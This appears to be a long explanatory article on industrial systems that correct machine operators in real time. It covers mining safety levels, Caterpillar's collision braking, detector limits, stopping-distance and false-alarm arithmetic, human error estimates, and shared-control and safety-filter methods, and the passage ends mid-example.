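# AI that corrects machine operators in real time: error rates, waste, responsibility and the safety case

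## What it means for a machine to correct its operator

Some industrial machines have sensors and software that monitor the operator's commands and change any that the software classifies as mistakes. The operator is the person controlling the machine, whether from the cab, at a panel or remotely. An intervention is any action by the system that changes, limits or replaces the operator's command. It can range from a slight change in a setting to an emergency stop, and it takes effect while the work goes on, usually faster than a supervisor could step in.

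A simple example is the wheel loader, a machine with a wide front bucket that moves gravel around quarries and building sites. It reverses many times an hour, and the operator sees poorly to the rear. Suppose a worker on foot walks behind it as it backs up. Radar and a camera detect the worker, an alarm sounds in the cab, and the monitor shows a red box around the person. If the operator takes no evasive action, the emergency brakes engage automatically. Once the critical zone behind the machine is clear, the operator regains control. Caterpillar's product page, *Collision Mitigation System for Medium Wheel Loaders*, describes this sequence and lists the camera's range as roughly 16 metres behind the machine.

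A machine that corrects its operator is designed to overrule a person, because its designers expect that even a competent operator will sometimes fail to see someone. Arguments about the control of AI usually concern whether a person can overrule the machine, and that question arises here too. Somebody has to decide the system's authority, meaning how far it may change the operator's command and whether the operator can cancel the change. Caterpillar's asphalt rollers will not move off when an object is in the way, but a switch on the propel lever lets the operator override this, as Waldschmidt (2026) reports in *Caterpillar Debuts New Collision Prevention Technology for Asphalt Compactors*. The switch is useful when the system is wrong, but dangerous if the operator mistakenly overrides a correct intervention.

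These corrections do not make the loader self-driving. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, a report on road vehicles, states that a function leaves the driver's role unchanged if it steps in only for a specific event, such as a likely collision, and does not control the vehicle's motion between events. This distinction carries over fairly well to industry, where the operator is still driving and still has to watch.

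### Informing, warning and intervening

The mining industry already has terms for how far such a system goes, from the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table (EMESRT), through which mining companies influence how manufacturers design equipment. *Delivering Capable Vehicle Interaction Outcomes* (Egan, 2023) presents EMESRT's 2015 model, which sorts defences against vehicle accidents into nine levels. The first six include site layout, vehicle separation, operating procedures, and the operator's training and fitness for work. The last three concern events in or around the cab as a hazard develops. The time scales in the table come from *EMESRT Level 9 in an Autonomous World* (2025), an account of the model by the industry website OpenAutonomy.

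| Level | What the system does | Examples | Who changes the machine's motion | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, operator awareness | Informs | Cameras, mirrors, live maps | The operator | Minutes |
| 8, advisory controls | Warns | Proximity, fatigue and overspeed alerts | The operator | Seconds |
| 9, intervention controls | Intervenes | Blocked start, gradual stop, automatic braking | The system | Milliseconds |

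The milliseconds refer to the system's response. A loaded truck takes a good deal longer than that to stop.

The boundary between levels 7 and 8 is not very sharp. The NSW Resources Regulator, the mine-safety authority of New South Wales, Australia, bases its guidance on the EMESRT model, and its consultation draft *Roads or other vehicle operating areas* (2025) puts some alerts at level 7 as well. In the draft, level 7 equipment should let the operator know what the threat is, where it is, how far away it is, where it is heading and how fast. Level 8 adds urgency and, in some systems, a specific instruction on how to react. *Collision prevention*, from the equipment maker Epiroc, divides the levels slightly differently, assigning level 7 to systems that alert the operator and level 8 to systems that advise.

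There is no such disagreement about level 9, where the system takes control. The New South Wales draft includes some simple devices at this level, such as interlocks that prevent a machine from starting, a retarder that limits a truck's speed on a descent, and a mechanism that stops a vehicle from rolling backwards. Its most elaborate entry is collision avoidance, which slows or stops the vehicle. The draft also provides for the system to give way to an operator who takes evasive action, and for a manual override so that the operator can recover the vehicle after the system has stopped it.

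Egan draws the main dividing line lower down, between levels 7 and 8. In the EMESRT account, technology at levels 1 to 7 helps people do their existing work better, while technology at levels 8 and 9 replaces that work. This makes some sense, since an operator who waits for the alarm has handed over part of the looking. But a warning still leaves the operator to choose the response, and an operator who knows that the alarm is mistaken can carry on. At level 9, the operator has only whatever override the designer has provided.

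Whether a mine needs level 9 is a matter of judgement. Margetts (2023), presenting the New South Wales regulator's position, stressed that the law obliges companies running mines to seek and assess stronger controls such as those at levels 8 and 9. Under the later draft guide, companies strengthen the first seven levels before considering levels 8 and 9, which may turn out to be unnecessary. The two positions are compatible because companies can be obliged to assess a control without being obliged to install it. Starting with the first seven levels also makes practical sense. On a road that forces trucks and pedestrians together all day, an automatic brake would be compensating for a bad layout and would probably stop the trucks repeatedly.

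The NSW Resources Regulator published a final version of the guide in July 2025. Mines in the state must now complete an extra report after every reportable vehicle interaction. The report is meant to help the industry assess all incidents using one framework and a common language, according to the regulator's *Roads or other vehicle operating areas ancillary reporting requirements*.

OpenAutonomy describes level 9 on driverless trucks as an independent safety layer, often with its own sensors, that brakes when the main driving software makes a bad decision. The mechanism may be much the same as on machines with an operator, but here it corrects other software because there is no operator to correct.

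### Where the AI is, and where it is not

Many of these devices use no AI. An overspeed retarder needs only a speed reading and a limit. In Epiroc's description of level 9, vehicles slow or stop for pedestrians and objects "equipped with sensors", so the system does not have to recognise a person in an image. However, everyone on the site has to carry a sensor.

Automatic intervention is not especially new. In a presentation for the South African supplier Booyco Electronics, Lourens (2023) dates the company's first diesel tractor with underground level 9 control to 2010, at Tavistock Colliery. Lourens also lists a coal terminal and a distribution centre's forklifts among the company's installations.

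Many of the systems now on sale are hybrids: a learned detector finds the hazard and fixed rules determine the response. A learned detector is software that engineers have trained on large numbers of examples, in this case images, until it can pick out people it has never seen before. Caterpillar's loader camera, which distinguishes people from background objects, does the sort of work for which engineers normally use one. What comes after the detection is much plainer. Caterpillar (2025) gives the rule for Motion Inhibit, the function that keeps a stationary loader from backing into something:

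- the loader has stood still for at least 15 seconds;
- the operator shifts from park to reverse;
- the detection system finds an object or a person in the critical zone behind the machine.

When all three hold, reverse gear does not engage. On the asphalt rollers that Waldschmidt describes, the waiting time is 2 seconds, and the function also blocks forward travel. An engineer chose these numbers instead of training them into a network, and another engineer can read and dispute them.

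Engineers can check a rule of this kind case by case, because it has few inputs and always gives the same output for the same inputs. They can only estimate how often the detector will overlook a person, by testing it on many scenes, which may not resemble the site. A hybrid system is therefore about as reliable as its detector, however well its rules are written.

### Safety interventions and quality corrections

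The loader that brakes for a pedestrian can also correct errors that harm the day's output rather than a person. Its payload system weighs each bucket on the move, and the more advanced version includes what Caterpillar calls tip-off assist, which automates part of the last bucket so that the load reaches its target weight. An operator who misjudges that bucket sends out a truck that is too heavy or not full.

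Emergency braking is a safety intervention, which aims to prevent injury or damage, usually by slowing or stopping the machine. Tip-off assist is a quality correction, which aims to prevent scrap, loss or poor output, usually by changing a setting. Both may use the same sensors and come from the same software company, but their errors have different consequences. A needless emergency stop wastes a few seconds and may jolt the operator, while a failure to stop can kill. Overloading and underloading are both ordinary commercial losses, and a designer can compare their costs.

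Stopping the machine is also less suited to quality problems. A stopped loader is safe in most places, but a process that halts halfway may spoil its contents. Quality corrections therefore tend to be made while the machine is running, sometimes continuously. Caterpillar (2026) describes Cat Grade, a system for dozers, excavators and motor graders that uses sensors and automated controls to produce an accurate surface. A system that guides the blade along a whole pass is closer to automation than to correction by the road-vehicle test above, and the border between the two is less clear here than for emergency braking.

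Sometimes a single intervention has to serve both purposes. A roller that stops abruptly on fresh asphalt can leave a bump in the surface. Waldschmidt reports that the roller's automatic braking therefore switches off the drum's vibration and slows the machine more gently. But a gentler stop from the same speed takes more distance, so the designers have had to decide how much extra stopping distance to accept to keep the surface smooth.

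### When the system is wrong

A *false intervention* is one that happens when the operator's action was acceptable, even if the sensors were accurate. Suppose a roller's radar correctly detects a tipped-over traffic cone and the system blocks the machine, although the operator was about to steer safely around the cone. That intervention is false even though every component worked as designed.

A *missed intervention* is the opposite failure, in which the operator does something dangerous or wasteful and the system does nothing or acts too late, for example by braking with too little room left to stop. Caterpillar warns on its product page that the loader's system may not detect people who are lying down or crouching, or anyone when poor light, rain, snow or fog impairs the cameras. Designers can usually reduce missed interventions by making the system more sensitive, but this causes more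 false ones. Much of the engineering aims to reduce missed interventions while adding fewer false ones.

A *safety function* is a machine function whose failure would increase the risk of harm. The loader's service brake is one example. Automatic braking is also one if people on the site depend on it, or if braking at the wrong moment could cause an accident. Product labels don't help much in deciding whether a function qualifies. Caterpillar calls the loader package an "operator assist feature" and the emergency braking within it a "safety feature".

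The *safe state* is the condition the system puts the machine in when it intervenes or fails. For a loader on level ground, that means stopped with the brakes applied. But a haul truck that stops just past a blind crest becomes an obstacle for the truck behind it. The New South Wales draft lists a gradual "slow-stop" among the level 9 mechanisms.

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A camera-based brake that works in a dry, well-lit quarry may not work on a foggy site at dusk, so a safety case with evidence only from the quarry doesn't show that the machine is safe on the foggy site.

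### Caterpillar's decision for 2027

Caterpillar's collision warning and collision mitigation technologies were previously optional and available only on select models and configurations, according to RER's *Caterpillar Makes Advanced Safety Technologies Standard on Construction Equipment* (2026). In May 2025 the company offered its warning system with Motion Inhibit as an option on medium wheel loaders, and in March 2026 it presented the fuller package with automatic emergency braking at the CONEXPO trade show in Las Vegas. On 16 November 2026, Caterpillar (2026) announced that it is making these technologies standard on most of its new machines. The Construction Index's *Cat makes collision warning tech standard* (2026) reports that the change will take place throughout 2027. Caterpillar describes itself as the world's leading maker of construction and mining equipment, so many operators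 will work with such a system without anyone on their site having chosen it.

Two of the functions in Caterpillar's loader package only warn the operator, while the other two control the machine's movement. The radar-based collision warning sounds and displays an alert when an object is in the critical zone, with alert levels that change with ground speed to reduce nuisance alarms. People Detection alerts the operator to a person near the machine. Motion Inhibit keeps a stationary machine from moving towards a hazard, and automatic emergency braking stops one that is already moving.

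Even where the technology is standard, a machine may not have all four functions. Gribbins (2026) writes in *Caterpillar Makes Its Collision Warning Technology Standard. Other Brands Should Follow* that some machines can intervene automatically, "depending on configuration". The name is not a reliable guide either, since the 2025 option was called a Collision Warning System but could also block a gear selection and apply the brake. A contractor who takes delivery of a new machine in 2027 will have to check which functions it has, and so will the operator, who may otherwise rely on automatic braking that the machine lacks.

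When the loader detects someone in the critical zone, it alerts the operator. With a subscription and compatible hardware, it also sends the event in real time to VisionLink, Caterpillar's fleet-management software, where managers can track how often this happens. Waldschmidt reports that the rollers' owner can choose to have a video clip sent whenever the emergency braking activates.

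## How the system decides that the operator is making a mistake

The system infers a mistake in four steps, since no sensor measures one directly: it takes sensor measurements, estimates what the machine and everything near it are doing, predicts what the operator's current command will cause, and compares that prediction with a limit to decide whether to intervene. For the reversing loader, this means detecting the worker, estimating the gap and the closing speed, calculating the loader's stopping distance, and braking when the gap is barely larger than that distance. Each step relies on the output of the one before, so an early error can affect the braking decision.

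Quality corrections follow the same steps. If the scale that tip-off assist relies on reads 3% low, the loader overfills every truck by about 3% and records each load as correct.

### What the sensors miss

The machine's own sensors measure speed, gear, steering angle and pedal position. Designers can monitor the surroundings with radar, cameras, satellite positioning, radio tags or lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. All of these work less well on a real site than on a clean test track. For *Issues in collision avoidance*, Rowland (2025) interviewed suppliers of such systems to surface mines. Mitch Tanzer of Wabtec said that dust, rain and fog reduce visibility, and Brian Jones of Matrix Design Group said that somebody has to keep cleaning the cameras in a dusty mine. Neither gave figures, but suppliers have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own products.

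A dirty lens is dangerous partly because the failure can go unnoticed. A camera covered in mud may produce the same output as a clean one facing an empty road, so the system needs to check its own sensors as well as the road. Tanzer counts real-time health checks among the features of advanced systems and considers AI cameras deficient in them, though Wabtec sells collision avoidance itself and is not a neutral judge of rival equipment.

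Occlusion, where one object hides another, is harder to fix. Cameras and lidar need a clear line of sight to the worker, which a stockpile or parked truck can block. Radio tags can help because some signals pass around or through obstacles, but a system that relies on tags can't detect a visitor without one, even in plain view.

### Turning measurements into an estimate

The software next has to work out what the measurements represent. In a camera system, a learned detector finds the people in each image. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) surveys earlier research and reports that detection is less accurate when the lighting varies, when objects hide part of a person and when workers stand close together. The studies it surveys concern helmets and other protective equipment, a task closely related to detecting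 people. One of them reported a mean average precision above 0.85 on construction images. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. It can't be converted into a chance of missing a worker behind a loader, because it averages over many images and confidence settings, while a detector on a loader runs at one setting and processes a long series of images of the same worker.

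A detector's errors are also hard to predict on scenes unlike its training examples. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes several ways of detecting pedestrians from an orchard vehicle. One method classified whole camera images by whether they contained a person and whether that person was in the vehicle's path. It seemed to work on the test data but did less well in the field. Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines each object in an image, used the same kind of camera and worked well outdoors. The researchers preferred to combine its outlines with distance measurements and check whether anyone had entered the space ahead. A lidar method that looked for the bright reflection of high-visibility vests worked well up to 4 metres.

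The system also has to estimate the state of its own machine, which gets less attention than person detection. *Off-road advanced driver assist systems in the South African mining industry*, an article from ISTVS, a research society for off-road vehicles, lists wet and undulating dirt roads, gradients, side slopes, widely varying payloads, tyre wear and dust as reasons why automatic braking performs unevenly in mines. Most of these affect how quickly the machine can stop rather than person detection, and the software may not measure them directly.

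A satellite receiver with a single antenna uses a truck's movement to work out which way it is facing, so it cannot determine the heading of a truck that has been standing still. This is probably why Tanzer lists "instant heading on take-off" as a selling point. Without it, the system could be wrong about the truck's direction for the first few metres, when a light vehicle may be parked just in front.

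### Predicting what the command will cause

The core of the prediction for a collision system is the distance the machine needs to stop:

d = v t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the stopping distance, v the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect, and a the deceleration once they do. The machine covers the first part, v t, at full speed during the delay. The second part is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

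A truck travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, needs 30.9 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s². If an automatic system takes half a second to respond, the truck travels 5.6 metres before braking and stops in about 36 metres. If an operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and press the pedal, it stops in about 48 metres.

The table adds two errors in the estimate of the truck's state. Both assume that the brakes produce the same force as before.

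| Truck at 40 km/h | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System brakes, 0.5 s delay | 5.6 m | 30.9 m | 36 m |
| Operator brakes, 1.5 s delay | 16.7 m | 30.9 m | 48 m |
| System brakes, truck 20% heavier than estimated | 5.6 m | 37.0 m | 43 m |
| System brakes, on a 10% downhill slope missing from the estimate | 5.6 m | 60.3 m | 66 m |

The slope matters most because gravity cancels nearly half the deceleration. On the slope, a system that assumes level ground would start braking 36 metres from an obstacle and hit it at considerable speed. A system that always assumes the steep slope and the heavier load would allow about 95 metres to stop, so on level ground with the expected load it would intervene nearly 60 metres too early.

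The same formula gives the range a sensor needs. With a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², the 16-metre range of Caterpillar's rear camera is enough for a loader reversing at up to about 25 km/h. The orchard vehicle detects vests within 4 metres, which is enough for speeds up to about 11 km/h. The truck in the example needs at least 36 metres, and Tanzer says AI cameras do not yet have the range heavy vehicles need.

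A warning has to sound well before automatic braking would start, because the machine travels another 11 metres in the extra second the operator takes to respond. The system therefore has to predict further ahead, and more of the encounters it flags would have ended safely without intervention.

### Adding steering to the prediction

Operators can avoid a collision by steering as well as by braking, so a prediction that ignores steering will often be wrong. Suppose two of these trucks approach each other on a two-way haul road, each at 40 km/h. If both have automatic braking, they need 73 metres between them to stop in time, which they would cover in 3.3 seconds at their combined speed. The system therefore has to decide whether to brake while the trucks are still more than three seconds from meeting. On a bend, the trucks may be pointing straight at each other at that moment, even though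 both operators are about to follow the road and pass safely.

ISTVS notes that South Africa is the only country that requires mines to use technology that slows and stops earth-moving machines when there is a significant risk of collision. Many suppliers have entered the market with poor products. Most are add-ons, and the standard interface through which they control a machine allows only braking. According to researchers at the University of Pretoria, who have worked on this problem for several years, designers compensate by making the systems very conservative, which leads to many false interventions, lost production, extra wear and resistance from users.

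The group's early work, *Collision Prediction and Optimal Trajectory Generation for Collision Avoidance Systems* (2021), combined braking with steering and compared three ways of planning an escape path. One used deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Another searched a lattice of possible paths, and the third sampled paths at random. The researchers tested these methods on encounters from the EMESRT scenarios, the mining industry's standard set. Initial results showed a wider choice of safe manoeuvres and benefits when vehicles met at high speed.

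Swerving helps at high speed because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to swerve sideways by a fixed amount grows roughly in proportion to speed. At 40 km/h, a truck turning with a sideways acceleration of 0.3 g (about 3 m/s²) moves 4 metres to the side in about 18 metres of travel, not counting the time its wheels take to turn. Braking to a stop takes 31 metres.

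In 2024 the Pretoria group published a different prediction method, which estimates the steering that the operators might do and could advise them which way to turn. It works as follows:

1. For each vehicle, the software takes a range of possible steering rates and calculates the path that each would produce, leaving out turns that would exceed 0.3 g sideways.
2. It assigns each steering rate a probability from a bell curve, so some paths count as more likely than others.
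3. It lays the paths out on a grid for each vehicle, giving the probability that the vehicle will pass through each part of the site.
4. It multiplies the two grids together and rescales the result to a collision score between 0 and 100.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software predicts a collision.

The researchers simulated one encounter in which the vehicles met head-on and another in which they passed each other. The highest scores differed markedly, so a suitable threshold could flag the head-on encounter without flagging the other. A braking-only system that predicts straight paths can easily confuse the two.

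This supports the idea but doesn't show that it reduces false interventions on a mine. Two simulated encounters can't give an error rate, and the group still had to choose a reasonable threshold and test how robust the method was. The bell curve, the grid size and the number of steering rates all affect the score considerably. Similarly, in simulations of the group's earlier steering model, the prediction missed no potential collision but still raised some false alarms. More recently, van Aswegen and Hamersma (2025), in *Collision prevention systems in the mining industry*, released data from experiments and simulations on one model that plans braking and another that plans steering.

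Research on road vehicles gives some further support. Tolksdorf (2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in decisions had safety benefits, and that evasive steering created chances to avoid a collision that emergency braking alone did not. But public roads have marked lanes and fairly uniform surfaces, while a haul road may have a steep drop on one side. A false intervention could also be much worse if the system steers rather than just advises, because a truck that swerves needlessly may leave its lane, whereas one that brakes needlessly usually stops within it.

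### Setting the limit, and the problem of intent

In the last step, the system compares its prediction with a limit, such as a minimum gap, a time to collision, a probability or a weight tolerance. The right limit depends on the consequences of false and missed interventions.

Even an accurate prediction of the machine's path doesn't account for what the operator is about to do. A loader operator filling a truck drives straight at its side many times an hour, and a skilled one stops close to it. Suppose the loader approaches at 8 km/h and the operator means to stop half a metre short. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 1.2 metres, so the operator starts to brake when the gap is 1.7 metres. The automatic system has a half-second delay, so it has to act when the gap is 2.3 metres to prevent contact. At that point, an operator who is about to brake is still driving the same way as one who has forgotten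 the truck is there.

The operator can wait longer because they planned the stop from the beginning and do not have to react. Only the system has the half-second delay, since it has to wait for evidence and then for the brakes. A less skilled operator who slows down early does not trigger an intervention, so on this kind of task the better operator may get more false interventions.

Designers can relax the limit at low speed or around known trucks, but a person may be standing beside the truck. Information about the operator is more helpful. The same approach to a truck is much more likely to be a mistake if a fatigue camera detects that the operator's eyes are closed. If the operator is looking at the truck with a foot over the brake, the approach is probably intentional, though people do misjudge hazards they are looking straight at.

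Accident investigators also have to judge whether an operator made a mistake, but they have far better evidence. The NSW Resources Regulator uses an analysis tool that separates unintentional errors from deliberate departures from a rule or procedure. The tool also considers what influenced the behaviour, from the individual up to the organisation. In 2024 the regulator reviewed such analyses for 267 notifiable incidents. An investigator can take days over that judgement and ask the people involved, while a braking system has only a fraction of a second.

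A system can avoid the question of intent by checking for forbidden acts. *MonitorVLM* (2025) presents a system for mines that uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to check for a list of 40 common and dangerous violations. These include doing maintenance while standing in a raised loader bucket and passing objects across running machinery. Standing in the bucket to do maintenance is against the rules whatever the worker's reason. But many of the listed violations concern people around the machine rather than the operator's commands, and some still require someone to set a limit, such as the minimum distance for "Standing too close to lifting machinery during startup".

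### How often operators make errors

The value of a detection depends partly on how common errors are. Estimates of error rates usually come from human reliability analysis, a set of methods for estimating the probability that a person will get a task wrong. Engineers developed many of these methods for nuclear plants.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is one of the most widely used methods for estimating the probability of human error. Williams proposed it in 1985. An assessor chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and then adjusts that probability for conditions that make errors more likely. SPAR-H, a method from the US nuclear industry, starts from one error probability for diagnosing a situation and another for carrying out an action. The table gives some of the published starting values.

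| Method | Type of task | Nominal error probability | Roughly one error in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEART | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 2 |
| HEART | Fairly simple, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 11 |
| HEART | Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 | 50 |
| HEART | Completely familiar and highly practised, under very good conditions | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
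| SPAR-H | Diagnosis | 0.01 | 100 |
| SPAR-H | Action | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The maximum HEART multipliers in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) are about 17 for being unfamiliar with a task, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction and 1.4 for boredom. Time of day makes a difference by a factor of about 2.4, with performance best around four in the afternoon and worst around three in the morning.

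The assessor also judges how much of each condition applies. If m is the condition's multiplier and p is the proportion that applies, the nominal error probability is multiplied by (m − 1) × p + 1. For example, a routine task might have a nominal probability of 0.02, and time pressure a multiplier of 11. An assessor who judges that 40% of the time pressure effect applies multiplies the probability by 5 and gets 0.10. Another who judges that 10% applies multiplies it by 2 and gets 0.04. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ only because the assessors chose different proportions.

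The data behind the multipliers are also uneven. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and other items, but only 180 papers met their criteria, which included usable error data and at least ten participants per condition. They kept 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged, in some cases because they found nothing to contradict them. They are confident that the conditions matter and about their relative importance, but less confident about the size of their effects.

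In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nine teams used four methods to predict how licensed crews would perform in a power-plant simulator, and researchers compared the predictions with the crews' actual performance. The teams gave significantly different probabilities for each possible failure, though most gave higher probabilities to the harder tasks. One of the methods, SPAR-H, produced somewhat less consistent numbers than another. Teams that gave similar probabilities sometimes had quite different reasons.

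Only four crews took part, so the study provided little evidence about whether the probabilities themselves were right. Even if all four crews succeed at a task, the error probability could still be as high as about 53%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a figure like 0.001 would take thousands of attempts.

ONR's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a review for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that the methods in common use are older than computer interfaces and can perform poorly for tasks that use them. Working in a cab with several screens and an automatic brake is quite different from the tasks behind these figures. The probabilities also count errors whether or not they cause harm, and most errors on a site are harmless because nobody is in the way. The figures do show that error rates of one in a hundred and one in a thousand are both plausible, so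 a designer who needs to know which applies will have to measure it.

### Are most accidents due to human error?

Suppliers often justify automatic intervention by saying that people cause most accidents. Rowland calls human error "the primary contributing factor to most accidents", and some figures seem to confirm this. Tilbury (2009) describes an analysis of 508 mining incidents in Queensland, Australia, in which human factors contributed to unsafe acts in 95% of cases. *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* (2015), from the US government's road-safety agency, NHTSA, assigned the "critical reason" for the crash to the driver in 94% of cases, based on a weighted sample of 5,470 US crashes.

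But the critical reason is only the last event in the chain that leads to a crash. If a driver brakes too late on a badly designed bend with worn tyres, the late braking is the critical reason. NHTSA warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as assigning fault. Streetsblog (2022) reported that the agency removed the 94% figure from its materials in early 2022, days after Jennifer Homendy, head of the US National Transportation Safety Board, criticised it.

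The Brady review, a report to the Queensland Parliament on 47 deaths in the state's mines, gives a rather different picture from the 95% figure. It found that 17 of the deaths involved no human error by the person who died. Almost all of the deaths resulted from failures of systems, organisation, supervision or training, with or without an error, and the review concluded that human error alone would not have caused them. In ten incidents, people knew about a fault but nobody acted. Engineers Ireland's *Serious accidents, mine safety and high reliability organisations* concludes that investigators should not reduce an accident to a single cause such as human error, because this can hide the failures behind it.

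The Queensland findings conflict less than they seem to. An analyst who asks whether somebody did something unsafe will nearly always find that somebody did, while one who asks whether the accident would still have happened with the missing barrier in place or the worker trained will often find that it would not. *A systems approach to accident causation in mining* (Lenne, Salmon and colleagues, 2012) used the same type of classification as the 508-incident analysis and still recommended that efforts to reduce unsafe acts concentrate on organisational climate, planning and supervision.

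Human error is present in most accidents, but this doesn't mean that a machine which corrects its operator would prevent most of them. The error may be a mechanic's or a pedestrian's, or a decision made weeks earlier. About half of the 508 incidents involved skill-based errors, which are slips in routine actions, and automatic braking could plausibly catch some of these. Accident records also leave out the occasions when an operator noticed something wrong and prevented an accident. A system that overrules operators could prevent some of these interventions.

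### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose, for illustration, that operators make one dangerous error in every 1,000 manoeuvres, and that the system detects 99% of these errors but also intervenes in 0.5% of acceptable manoeuvres. Over 100,000 manoeuvres, the system catches 99 of the 100 dangerous errors. It also intervenes falsely in about 500 of the 99,900 acceptable manoeuvres, so only about one intervention in six is correct.

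The reason is that acceptable manoeuvres vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so a small percentage of them is still a large number. If p is the proportion of manoeuvres that are dangerous, s the share of these that the system detects and f the false-alarm rate, the share of interventions that are right is

p s / (p s + (1 − p) f)

The next table changes the inputs, which are again illustrative.

| Dangerous errors | Detected | False-alarm rate | Right interventions | Missed | False interventions | Share right |
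|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 1 | 500 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | 0.1 | 500 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 2% | 100 | 0.1 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1 | 100 | 50% |

In the second row the operators are ten times better, and the system's interventions are almost always wrong, though the system hasn't changed. A product that performs respectably on a chaotic site may seem useless on a well-run one. The third row has a more sensitive limit, which prevents nine out of ten of the remaining misses but quadruples the false interventions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a miss. If a miss would kill someone, 1,500 extra stops may be justified, provided that the operators don't respond by switching the system off.

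A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per manoeuvre also requires a much lower error rate per check. Software that checks for danger ten times a second makes 200 checks in a 20-second manoeuvre. If the checks were independent, each could be wrong only about once in 40,000 times. Successive images resemble each other, so the real requirement is less strict, but a detector that wrongly reports a person in one image in a thousand would still cause far too many stops if every report triggered the brakes. Designers can require a detection to persist over several images before the system acts. This removes many brief errors, but at 40 km/h each extra tenth of a second adds 1.1 metres to the stopping distance.

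## How the correction takes effect and what the operator can still do

Once the software has classified a command as a mistake, it can block the command, limit it, blend it with a command of its own or replace it. These methods leave the operator with different amounts of control and fail in different ways.

| Method | What the system needs | What reaches the machine | Example | Typical failure |
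|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The command and a yes-or-no condition | Nothing | Reverse gear does not engage | The machine can't move away from danger |
| Limiting | The command and a maximum | The command, up to the maximum | Speed cap on a descent | The maximum is too high to protect anyone, or too low to do the job |
| Blending | Both commands and a weight | A weighted average | Motorised steering assistance | The average is worse than either command |
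| Replacing | A trigger and a full command from the system | The system's command alone | Automatic emergency braking | The machine carries out the system's error in full |

Blocking is the easiest type of correction to check. Caterpillar's Motion Inhibit keeps a stationary loader from moving, so engineers only have to show that standing still is acceptable. It usually is, but a loader at the foot of a crumbling quarry face needs to reverse at once, and a false detection behind it could prevent that.

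Limiting leaves direction and timing to the operator and removes only the part of a command that exceeds the limit. The operator may not notice the limit, because the pedal can feel the same, and may be surprised when the limit lifts and the machine speeds up.

Under replacement, the operator's command has no effect until the intervention ends. This is fairly simple for braking, because the system only has to decide when and how hard to brake. A system that takes over steering also has to choose a path, and it can choose a bad one.

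### Blending two commands

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review shared control in healthcare robotics and give the usual formula for blending. With k as the system's share, it is

u = (1 − k) u_operator + k u_system

Here u is the command that reaches the machine. At k = 0 the operator has full control, and at k = 1 the system does. If k is 0.4 and the operator requests 5 m/s while the system requests a stop, the machine travels at 3 m/s. But a fixed blend only reduces a mistaken command and sets no limit on it, so an operator who has learned that the machine is sluggish in that spot can request 8 m/s and get 4.8.

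Averaging can be even worse for steering. Suppose a boulder lies ahead, and the operator steers left around it while the system steers right. Either command would avoid the boulder, but an equal blend sends the machine straight into it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses this by requiring the combined command to pass a safety check.

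Designers can also vary k while the machine is working. Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that raise or lower it according to the confidence of the software's estimate of the person's intention, or the distance to the nearest obstacle. This is sensible as long as the system's own errors don't distort the measurements that set k.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, analyse a rule that regulates assistance according to the pilot's workload, calculated from the size of the pilot's control input and how quickly it changes. Faulty assistance changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the workload, and the rule can adapt to the changed workload and keep admitting the faulty assistance. To prevent this, they propose running a model of the aircraft and pilot without assistance alongside the real flight, and taking the workload limits from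 the model. In simulations of an F-16 tracking a pitch angle, this kept the limits from drifting under four severe kinds of unsafe assistance. The method depends on a mathematical model of a well-trained pilot, and excavator operators, who vary in skill and tire during a shift, may be harder to model.

Some machines divide the controls between the operator and the system instead of blending their commands. On a grader, for example, the operator could steer while the system sets the blade height. An operator who drives too fast can still prevent the system from holding the blade at the right height.

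### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter passes the operator's command through unchanged if it is acceptable and otherwise sends the closest acceptable command. Engineers often build the filter around a control barrier function, whose value measures the remaining safety margin. The value is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method using two car features, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

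The filter picks the command u that makes (u − u_operator)² as small as possible while satisfying

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a constant the designer chooses. Under this condition, the margin can shrink each second by no more than a fixed proportion of what is left. A large margin can therefore shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also uses this linear form for its safety filters, though the theory allows other curves.

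Suppose a vehicle is driving straight towards a person standing still 8 metres away. The designer has set a minimum gap of 2 metres and γ at 0.5 per second.

1. The margin is the gap minus the minimum, so h = 8 − 2 = 6 metres.
2. The margin shrinks at the vehicle's speed v, so dh/dt = −v.
3. The condition becomes −v ≥ −0.5 × 6, which means v can be at most 3 m/s.
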